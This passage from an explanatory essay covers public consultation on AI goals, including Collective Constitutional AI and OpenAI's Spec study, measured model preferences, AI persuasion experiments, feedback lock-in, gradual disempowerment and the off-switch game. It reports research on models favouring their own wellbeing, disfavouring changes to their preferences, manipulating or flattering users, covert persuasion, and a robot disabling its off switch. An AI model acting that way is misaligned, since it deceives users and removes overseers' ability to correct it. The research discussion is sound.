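Public resistance may also weaken. In the same round, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than their representatives. About 55% trusted chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that build them, which is strange because those companies decide how the chatbots behave. If disappointment with politicians leads people to gradually let chatbots make more decisions, they may hand power to companies they trust even less.

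These figures can't be read as percentages of humanity. The index calls its participants a representative sample of the globe, but the project's reports on individual rounds say that the dialogues aren't nationally representative polls. Participants need reliable internet access, and 67% of those in the ninth round were under 35. In the eighth round, 98% encountered AI at least once a week. The dialogues are useful evidence that the wish for human control isn't limited to Americans, but they can't show how common it is among people who have never used a chatbot.

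### Where agreement ends

People in these surveys broadly agree that humans should stay in control, that many people should share the gains from AI, and that life should still have the sense of purpose they find in work. They agree much less about what to give up for these aims.

For example, the eighth round asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to imagine that AI handled most tasks, and to choose between a future where everyone had a guaranteed job with shorter hours and better conditions, and one where everyone had a guaranteed income and work was no longer central. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 52% chose the jobs and 39% the income. Blue Rose had found a similar preference in an earlier poll of 12,000 Americans. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* adds that younger people and non-voters were the most likely to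 see freedom to pursue their own interests as a benefit of such a world, but fewer than 30% of them did.

The reasons people gave for choosing jobs were more divisive than the choice itself. Some said work gives life purpose and brings people together. Others feared a guaranteed income would make people lazy. One participant wrote that it would breed laziness, corruption and decadence, and 75% of Indonesian participants agreed, compared with 10% of Buddhist participants.

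Survey totals alone would not show an AI which kind of job to guarantee. If people want purpose, it should look for work they find worthwhile and leave alone anyone who finds purpose elsewhere. If they want to prevent idleness, it should make everyone work, even if the work is dull. The first policy would disappoint people who fear idleness, and the second would take away the freedom that supporters of a guaranteed income want.

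People may also want something that isn't available. About two-thirds of participants said their present job made a meaningful contribution to the world. It might be hard to say the same of a guaranteed job if everyone knew an AI could do it better and faster. The survey described jobs with shorter hours and better conditions, but people who value work for its usefulness might reject a job that existed only to keep them busy.

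Participants seemed to reverse themselves on whether people should get cash or public services. The project asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs. Free public services such as healthcare and education came first, with 57%, and direct cash came last, with 10%. But when the project asked how a global fund should deliver the wealth from AI, 67% wanted cash sent straight to people, and only 9% chose government grants or better public services.

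These answers resemble those of the students who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other, but they could also be consistent. The project suspects that people want good public services but don't trust public institutions to provide them. Most participants (56%) distrusted their government, and corruption was the most common worry about a fund. If so, making governments honest would change the answer to the second question. An AI that had recorded "people want cash" as a goal would miss this.

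Their views on who should govern such a fund were also mixed. Once the fund reached global scale, 69% preferred a large representative council to a small team of experts. But 48% wanted the council's members chosen mainly for their expertise, while 34% wanted elections. It might be hard to get both expertise and representation, since voters might not elect experts and a council of experts might not represent people well.

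Surveys therefore offer more support for prohibitions on AI than for positive goals. "AI should not decide the rules everyone lives under" is clear enough to act on, and people in many countries accept it even when told to assume it has drawbacks. A positive goal needs far more detail, much of it about trade-offs on which people disagree or haven't been asked. Pollsters could ask about more of these trade-offs by stating a drawback for each option, as the ninth round did. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, so pollsters would also have to ask each question in several ways.

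### A constitution written by a thousand Americans

Two AI companies took part in early attempts to bring public opinion into their decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* describes several experiments from 2023. In one, with OpenAI, members of the American public ranked the risks of language models that worried them most. They were particularly concerned about overreliance on systems that people don't fully understand, according to the Citizens Foundation (2023). OpenAI sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, and six participants later joined the company for a discussion. OpenAI said only that it would consider the findings.

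The experiment with Anthropic went further, because the researchers trained a model on what people said. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative in age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before writing one.

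Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way of reporting anything. AI agents can now send emails and fill in online forms, so researchers running the experiment today would have to let people vote on that statement.

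To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues first sorted participants by how they had voted. This produced two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the second:

score(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723. This table shows how some imaginary statements would have done.

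| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Score | In the constitution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.86 | Yes |
| 90% | 80% | 0.72 | No, by a hair |
| 100% | 40% | 0.40 | No |

Nearly four in five participants would agree with the last statement, yet it would fail because most of the smaller group would not. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. That description understates how well the process protects smaller groups, because a statement could reach 0.723 only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed with it. But it protects only the groups that the software detects. A religious minority whose members were scattered across both groups could object unanimously and have almost no effect on the score.

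The researchers also influenced the outcome. They supplied 21 statements to start the discussion, merged similar statements by hand and reworded the selected ones as instructions for an AI. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They set the cut-off for including statements so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, but a different cut-off would have been equally defensible.

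Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution: one used the public's and the other used Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the AI accessible to people with disabilities. It also mostly described good behaviour, while Anthropic's mostly described behaviour to avoid.

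The model with the public's constitution was about as capable as the one with Anthropic's. It answered 72.3% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 72.4% for the other model, and 85.6% of school mathematics problems, against 85.2%. It was also less prone to social stereotypes in all nine categories tested, especially disability. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness, but rated the model with Anthropic's constitution as slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

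On a test of political opinions, the public's model matched the views of every American political group two or three percentage points less closely than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. This probably isn't a failure, since participants had asked for an impartial AI. However, the model was more willing to answer factual questions that some people find controversial. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

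The experiment showed that a company can train a working model on principles written by the public. It did not establish that the model followed those principles, because the researchers had no direct way to measure this. On a typical statement, the gap between the share of participants who agreed and the share who disagreed was 75 percentage points. Participants might have agreed less on harder questions, since few people would oppose a statement such as that an AI should be respectful. The constitution listed each principle separately and left the model, rather than the public, to resolve conflicts between them.

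### OpenAI's test of its own specification

OpenAI started from its existing Model Spec and looked for places where the public disagreed. Participants did not have to read it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best reply is a matter of opinion, each with four possible answers. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to cover a range of realistic views, and the fourth came from its model GPT-4o. Participants ranked the four answers, explained their choices, and wrote their own criteria for judging the answers.

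OpenAI then gave the Spec to another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same answers according to the document. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. People and the model disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, as its list of limitations suggests, two random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average. Four answers make six pairs, so swapping two neighbouring answers would leave 83% agreement. A typical participant and the model would then have differed by about one swap. That is fairly close, but the Spec might not be the reason. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training included data about human preferences, which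 probably affected how it read the Spec. Repeating the exercise without the Spec would show how much of the agreement it produced.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the first, a reasoning model studied the cases where people and the Spec differed, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought the rankings closer together. In the second, a researcher proposed changes after reading the responses, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the AI to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But OpenAI hopes to consult many more than a thousand people, and a researcher can't read a million people's explanations.

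Some proposals only clarified what the Spec already intended, while others would have changed its principles. OpenAI reviewed all of them internally, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It also said that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's chain of command, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

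OpenAI had sensible reasons for not adopting everything people preferred. Someone comparing four answers about an election can't see what would happen if a campaign used the same model to send a million personalised messages. Participants also judged erotic content without having to consider children's safety or whether users might become emotionally dependent on the AI. But OpenAI could have explained these risks and asked people to rank the answers again. Instead, the reviewers raised the risks themselves and decided how much they mattered.

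OpenAI also did not show participants the final proposals, and it admits that its interpretation may not match what they meant. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people could, within minutes, reject a statement drafted on their behalf. OpenAI could have offered the same check with little effort, since it needed to ask only about a short list of changes.

The sample and the prompts limit the results further. Participants could write their explanations in their native language but had to read English, and people in Mexico or Japan who read English comfortably are unlikely to be typical of their countries. OpenAI also chose the prompts, so participants had little chance to express strong views on subjects it hadn't included, such as whether an AI should ever act without permission.

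### The last word

OpenAI published the participants' rankings so that other researchers could draw their own conclusions. In March 2026, it wrote that public feedback had led to many changes in the Spec since the first version, and that it was still investing in this kind of consultation. The company also updates the Spec in response to problems it finds in testing, changes in its safety policies and new products. Any employee can propose a change, but the company approves the final text, and the public has no vote.

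Anthropic also keeps control of its constitution. The company called its 2023 experiment possibly one of the first cases in which members of the public had "collectively directed the behavior of a language model". That was true of the experimental model, but Anthropic writes the 2026 constitution and can revise it without approval from any outside body. The constitution's status as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude means only that it takes precedence over Anthropic's other documents.

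There is a reasonable case for letting companies veto the public's proposals. They are responsible for what their models do, and they know about misuse that a participant would never see. A thousand people recruited online have no mandate to govern a product with hundreds of millions of users, and a binding vote would give people a reason to manipulate the result. But a company also profits from its models, so it has a stake in which proposals it accepts. It could keep a veto for safety and still publish every proposal with its reason for accepting or refusing it, which would let outsiders see whether it was using the veto to protect the public or its business.

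People outside the companies can also use public opinion to test AI models and publish the scores. They need access to a model, but not the company's permission. In October 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project described a test of how AI models handle free expression, built with input from 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India. A poor score on a test like this can embarrass a company that claims to reflect the public's values, though it can't force the company to rewrite its specification.

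All these consultations were about how a chatbot should behave, which is a reasonable place to begin and affects many people. But participants could not say whether the company should build a superintelligence or what such a system should aim for. So far, the public has been able to answer those questions only in opinion polls, which no developer has promised to follow.

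## How AI systems could set the goals if people do not

Polls and consultations haven't settled what advanced AI should aim for, but AI will affect the future anyway. Training may give models leanings that nobody chose. AI may change what people want, or learn from people whose opinions already come partly from AI. People may also hand over so many decisions that their wishes no longer affect what happens. In some of these cases the AI's owners would choose the goal, and in others nobody would. Some cases would also be much harder to undo than others.

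### Leanings acquired in training

A model specification covers only some of the choices a model will face. For the rest, the model relies on tendencies that its training happened to produce. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure these tendencies. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which event the model would prefer, allowing only the answer A or B. They also swapped the order of the options, because a model's answer can depend on which one comes first.

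They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain each model's choices. Every outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The function Φ turns the gap into a probability, much as σ does in a reward model. No utilities would fit well if a model answered at random or had circular preferences. The utilities did fit, and the fit was better for larger models. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named their own highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

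Some of the preferences were ugly. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as worth one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Yet it may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

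The ten-to-one figure is less precise than it sounds. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp(gap / a), where the gap is the difference between their values of b. If a model had the same gap but responded half as strongly to the number of lives, its slope would be halved and its rate would be squared, from ten to 100. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a model's poor handling of numbers as well as from a strong preference between countries.

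Exchange rates also depend on what the model is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on similar choices while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or had no task at all. The models' broad priorities stayed much the same, but the typical exchange rate changed by a factor of about 2.5 between settings. In a separate test on 15 countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the smallest model the least. Greater capability may make a model more consistent within one task without making it consistent across tasks. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) had already criticised survey-style tests of models' cultural values for lacking this kind of check.

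A model could also have a stable ranking of outcomes and not act on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, had coherent rankings. The fitted utilities predicted about 94% of held-back choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for an imaginary competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake compared the entries. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

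The models could have done better, since the entry won about 77% of comparisons when the prompt urged them to make an effort. When the prize was something harmful, it won only about 40%. Zhou and Ackerman also cite an earlier study in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. So a preference may affect what a model recommends even if the model won't work harder for it. A slight bias in advice could matter a lot if hundreds of millions of people ask for that advice.

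It is still unclear which measurements to trust. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on asking models what they prefer. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices with uncertain outcomes describe models' actions much better than stated preferences do. But inferring preferences from choices raises the same difficulty as inferring Ben's goals from his scrolling. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the value of an action can change with the assumptions about what happens next, even if preferences stay fixed.

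There is good evidence that models have leanings their makers didn't intend, but only weak evidence that they pursue those leanings as goals. Neither the AI nor its owner really chose these leanings. Owners can reverse them if they look for them and still control the model. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match a simulated citizens' assembly built from American census profiles, which reduced its political bias, including on new questions. They also found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strongest preferences had changed. They add that this doesn't show that present models resist such changes, but it would be a serious problem in a model that could resist.

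### AI that changes what people want

An AI trained to satisfy people can succeed by meeting their existing preferences or by changing those preferences to match what it provides. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary training methods don't distinguish between the two.

Those methods usually assume that a person has one fixed reward function, R. Carroll and colleagues write it as R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences. The AI's actions can change θ. If each action counts according to how the person feels when it happens, the AI's total score over H steps is

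R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + … + R_θ(H−1)(a(H−1))

Suppose a man dislikes conspiracy videos. The first one he sees is worth −100 to him, but it also converts him, so each later one is worth +100. Showing him no videos is worth 0, and showing him n videos is worth −100 + 100(n − 1), which is positive once n reaches 3. An AI that maximizes this total and plans at least three steps ahead will convert him, although he would have objected at the start and nobody told it to spread conspiracy theories.

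Using his original preferences instead would protect him in this case. But if he had been a conspiracy theorist when training began, the AI would keep showing him the videos and try to revive his interest if he ever lost it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose judgement counts, and each has a drawback.

| Whose judgement counts | Why it is attractive | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
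| The person at each moment | They are living through it | The AI gains by making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Hindsight can correct mistakes | Any manipulation pays if they end up approving |
| The person at the start | The AI seems to have no reason to change them | Early views become permanent, or the person ends up miserable |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | It leaves room for natural change | The AI can't help them improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
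| The person at each moment, with any influence on their development forbidden | They keep developing naturally | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person at the very next step | The AI can't plan to exploit later changes | Some manipulation works at once, and the AI is less capable |
| One privileged version of the person | The goal is clear | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version they could become | The AI acts only if all of them prefer it to doing nothing | They may agree on nothing |

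The entry about misery uses an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and keeps doing so after he comes to hate the life, because only his original wish counts. Coherent extrapolated volition belongs with the privileged versions, so it is clear whose judgement counts, but its designers still have to justify the choice.

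Limiting how far ahead an AI plans helps only partly. Influencing people often lowers an AI's reward at first and raises it later, so a short horizon can remove the incentive to do it. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, if the average reward after influencing someone is higher by any fixed amount, a long enough horizon makes influence the best policy. But clickbait works immediately and harms the site only later, when people stop trusting it, so a longer horizon discourages it. This is one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

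The same problem can affect chatbots. Raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds, so training can reward chatbots for flattering people or hiding information from them. Collecting new ratings later may not reveal the problem, because people whose preferences have changed may sincerely approve. The company chooses the training method, but what people want can change without the company or the public intending it. It is also unclear who would ask to reverse the change if the people affected would defend their new preferences.

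### How far AI can move people

This argument shows that an incentive exists, but experiments have to test whether AI can influence people enough for it to matter. Two from 2026 seem to have opposite results.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can persuade people who have agreed to talk. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

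In another experiment, either an AI or a professional fundraiser asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised about 21p more per person, and the fundraisers about 7p more, than a neutral chat. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that AI was more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

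The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with the debaters' 54, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

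Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied AI persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

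The open conversation moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point (uncertainty range −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect could be zero. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions showed a small effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

Most of the covert group heard little of the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But lack of exposure isn't the whole explanation, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about household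 bills is probably much less persuasive than a long argument.

Timing may also explain part of the gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while most covert remarks were days or weeks old. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point shift faded by the same proportion, about 3 points would remain, much closer to the covert result.

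The experiments therefore agree more than their headlines suggest. AI is very persuasive in a long conversation about a chosen subject, but most of the effect fades, and such conversations are uncommon in ordinary use. A company that wanted more influence could raise politics more often, but people might notice. Users found even the restrained chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Outsiders could also detect a campaign by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers.

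This is reassuring about a company that secretly adds a political instruction to an existing model, but less so about the problem Carroll and colleagues describe, because nobody had trained the covert chatbot to change minds. The people who wrote its instruction also chose the direction of influence, and could have stopped it by deleting a few lines. A system trained for years on people's reactions could find methods its owners never thought of, and it could influence tastes and habits that come up far more often than basic income.

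### Models that learn from people who learn from models

Companies train new models on what people write and prefer, and people get some of their opinions from existing models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, examine what happens when this goes on for a long time. Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity:

1. Each person keeps taking new measurements, which are slightly inaccurate.
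2. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs, giving each person's a weight of λ₁.
3. Each person combines their own measurements with the AI's answer, giving the answer a weight of λ₂.

People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier beliefs. They count those beliefs twice and pass the result back to the AI. Each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of an old belief by

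(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is 0.9, a belief has about 0.5% of its original weight after 50 trips, and new measurements gradually lead everyone to the truth. If it is 1.1, the belief has about 117 times its original weight after 50 trips. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, too slowly to outweigh it, so everyone becomes certain of an answer that depends on early errors. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group always settles on the truth when the number is at or below 1, and never does when it is above 1. With 100 people, the number passes 1 when λ₁ and λ₂ are both just over 0.1. Millions of users don't guarantee lock-in, because trust in each individual's contribution may fall as a group grows.

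Lock-in is easier in the model because nobody realises that the AI is repeating their own views or checks its answer against an outside source. The unknown quantity in the model also has a true value, but questions about what humanity should want may not have a true answer. For those questions, the closest equivalent of lock-in is public opinion that no longer responds to people's own experience.

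Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which copies of a small language model played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The simulated people started with different opinions on subjects such as population decline. On all four subjects, the group ended up close to one extreme. This shows that the mechanism can work with beliefs expressed in ordinary language, but language models told to trust an authority may adopt its views more easily than people do.

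The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations between about 167,000 users and versions of ChatGPT. The researchers picked out concepts related to morality, politics or religion and measured how varied they were. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers had data on three occasions when the site switched to a new version of a model, and the trend turned downwards each time. Among the most active users, the drop on the main measure was not quite statistically significant.

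These drops are consistent with a feedback loop, but Qiu and colleagues say they don't know what caused them. The users may have changed, or started using the chatbot for different tasks. A narrower range of subjects in people's messages also doesn't prove that their beliefs became more alike. The evidence so far makes the loop plausible but doesn't show that it is locking in anyone's values. An experiment could help, for example by randomly giving some people altered chatbot answers for several months.

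If lock-in did happen, neither the AI nor its owners would have chosen the outcome, which might depend on which opinions were slightly more common at the start. Owners would still control how strongly the AI learns from its users. In the mathematical model, lowering either that or users' trust in the AI far enough would undo the lock-in, because old beliefs would then lose weight each time they passed between users and the AI. But a population certain of its answer would see no reason to lower either.

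### Handing over decisions

People could also keep their own opinions but lose the means to act on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI seizing power. The paper, which Deger Turan co-wrote, extends the AI Objectives Institute's concern about markets and bureaucracies.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies and states depend on people. About 60% of American GDP goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%, so companies have to please people who earn wages. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and they risk revolt if they treat them too badly. Voting and shopping are visible ways to influence these institutions, but being needed may matter just as much. AI could weaken both:

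1. Companies replace workers with AI to cut costs and make faster decisions. Those that refuse lose business to those that don't.
2. People earn less, so companies have less reason to make what they want.
3. Governments get more of their tax from AI companies, and have less reason to educate or listen to citizens.
4. Automated police and armies carry out orders that human officers might have refused.
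5. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

Every AI in this story might do exactly what its owner asks. Economic growth could also hide the change, since people might become richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the worst case, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities. This resembles the theorem about omitted goods, where the omitted good is human welfare because businesses no longer have a reason to take it into account.

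Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would fix the economic problem by making citizens depend on the state, while the state depended less on them. They compare such a government to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, perhaps because it already had strong institutions, although it still needs Norwegians to staff its police and hospitals.

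The scenario also assumes a lot about the pace of events. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for combining uninterrupted AI progress with a gradual loss of human power. The two could conflict, because mass unemployment might lead to political upheaval, which could interrupt the chip factories and power grids that AI depends on. People may also act before they lose their leverage. The Blue Rose poll found that most Americans want humans to make all major decisions, though competition between companies and governments could override that wish.

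The argument rests mostly on historical and economic reasoning. No experiment could test all of it, but its individual steps are easier to check. Researchers could track labour's share of income, the share of corporate decisions that AI makes, and whether governments become less responsive as they rely less on taxing wages. At first, the owners of AI and the governments that use it would set the goals. Later, competition might leave them so little choice that nobody would be setting the goals. Laws and elections can reverse the early steps. Kulveit and colleagues think the last steps would be effectively permanent, because people would have lost the money, labour and political power they needed to change course. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

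### Whether an AI might choose better goals

Losing control of the goals might be good if AI chose better ones. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both hoped that AI could help correct humanity's moral errors, and someone might go further and let AI choose the goals. An AI might have no country or family to favour. People who reject letting AI choose have to admit that humanity could choose something terrible by itself.

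It is hard to tell whether an AI's goals are better than people's. Consistency is poor evidence, because a model could rank every outcome consistently and still value ten Americans the same as one Japanese person. People's approval is poor evidence if the AI obtained it by persuading them. The AI's own approval is circular, because the AI would be using its goals to judge those same goals. Designers could choose a standard in advance, such as what people would want on reflection, but then people would have set the most important part of the goal.

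AI's independence is also easy to exaggerate. Its leanings come from human writing, human ratings and a company's decisions about training, and some of these leanings change when it writes a video script instead of an essay. Letting an AI decide today would mostly mean accepting the mix of leanings those influences produced.

An AI with a real moral insight could explain it and let people decide. Some would refuse to listen, and delay can be terrible for those who suffer in the meantime. But a society that listens too slowly can still change its mind, which it could not do after giving permanent control to an AI with worse goals. This is a reason to use AI as an adviser, as long as people can check its advice. Checking would take more time than participants had in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, where a typical 14-minute conversation contained about 37 factual claims.

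## Ways to proceed while the goals remain unsettled

If people haven't finished stating humanity's goals and don't let AI choose them, they need a way to live with powerful AI in the meantime. They could build AI that checks with them before acting, postpone decisions they can't reverse, let communities set different rules, or slow AI down. Each option requires some agreement, though less than a complete statement of goals would.

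### An AI that asks first

Suppose an AI is clearing space on Ben's phone and finds 4,000 old photos. It estimates a 60% chance that he would be glad to lose them, which would be worth +10 to him, and a 40% chance that he treasures them, in which case deleting them would be worth −20. If it deletes them without asking, the average result is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Leaving them alone is worth 0. If the AI asks and Ben knows the answer, it deletes the photos only when he wants them gone:

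0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

An AI whose only aim is to serve Ben should therefore ask him, even if nobody has told it how he feels about his photos. Russell calls this kind of situation an assistance game. The AI's job is to maximise a reward function that only the person knows, so it has to learn from what the person says, does and allows.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the same reasoning to shutting an AI down. Their robot can act in a way that stops the person from intervening, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. They proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is better whenever the robot thinks its plan could turn out either well or badly. Even if the AI were 99% sure that Ben wanted the photos gone, deleting them at once would be worth 9.7 and asking would be worth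 9.9. Such an AI has a reason to keep its off switch working, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that the plan is bad.

That reason weakens if Ben makes mistakes. Let p be the chance that he wants the photos gone, and e the chance that he gives the wrong answer. Asking is then worth

10 × p × (1 − e) − 20 × (1 − p) × e

When p is 0.6, asking is worth 6 − 14e. If Ben is wrong one time in ten, that is 4.6, and asking is still the best option. If he is wrong more than about 43% of the time, the AI should leave the photos alone without asking. The table shows what happens as the AI becomes more confident.

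| Chance that Ben wants the photos gone | Deleting at once | Asking, if Ben never errs | Asking stops being best if Ben errs more than | The AI then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% of the time | Leaves the photos alone |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% | Deletes them without asking |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% | Deletes them without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Deletes them without asking |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, but they still find the same pattern. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the toddler's reach. A superintelligence might judge most adults to be about as reliable as toddlers on complicated questions, and it might be right. Its reason to defer would then be weakest for the decisions people understand least. It would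 also need to estimate how often Ben errs, and according to the opposite-goals result, it can't do that from his behaviour alone.

Designers can't solve this by making the AI permanently unsure. In the off-switch model, the robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful, and it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. An AI that asked about each of the 4,000 photos would be easy to control but almost useless.

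The model also treats the person as the only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. A superintelligence that could predict Ben's answer from his old messages might be in that position.

Disagreement causes a different kind of failure. Suppose the photos belong to a club with 100 members. Deleting them would be worth +10 to each of 60 members and −20 to each of the other 40. They all know what they want and answer honestly.

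| What the AI does | Average result per member |
|---|---|
| Follows a majority vote | −2 |
| Asks one member at random | −1.2 |
| Adds up everyone's gains and losses | 0 |
| Lets any member veto the deletion | 0 |
| Gives each member a separate copy to keep or delete | +6 |

The numbers are the same as Ben's, but asking now produces +6 only if the members can have separate copies. If they have to share one album, somebody must choose a rule for combining their preferences, and uncertainty about goals doesn't provide one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second human to future work. Russell mentions later versions of the game with several people, but still lists combining their interests as an open problem. This includes what to do about people with evil preferences and people who mainly want to have more than their neighbours.

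Russell also expects an uncertain AI to be cautious with anything whose value it doesn't know, and to favour actions that give people more choices. Having more choices would suit people who want different things for their own lives. This approach would work less well where one person's choices threaten another's safety, since an AI that made everybody more capable would also help people who want to hurt others.

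An assistance game therefore lets people leave out most details of their goals. Its designers still have to decide whose answers count, how to combine them and how far to trust them. They also have to give the AI a wide enough range of possible goals to consider, because if it ruled out that Ben treasures his photos, it would have no reason to ask.

### Reflecting before committing

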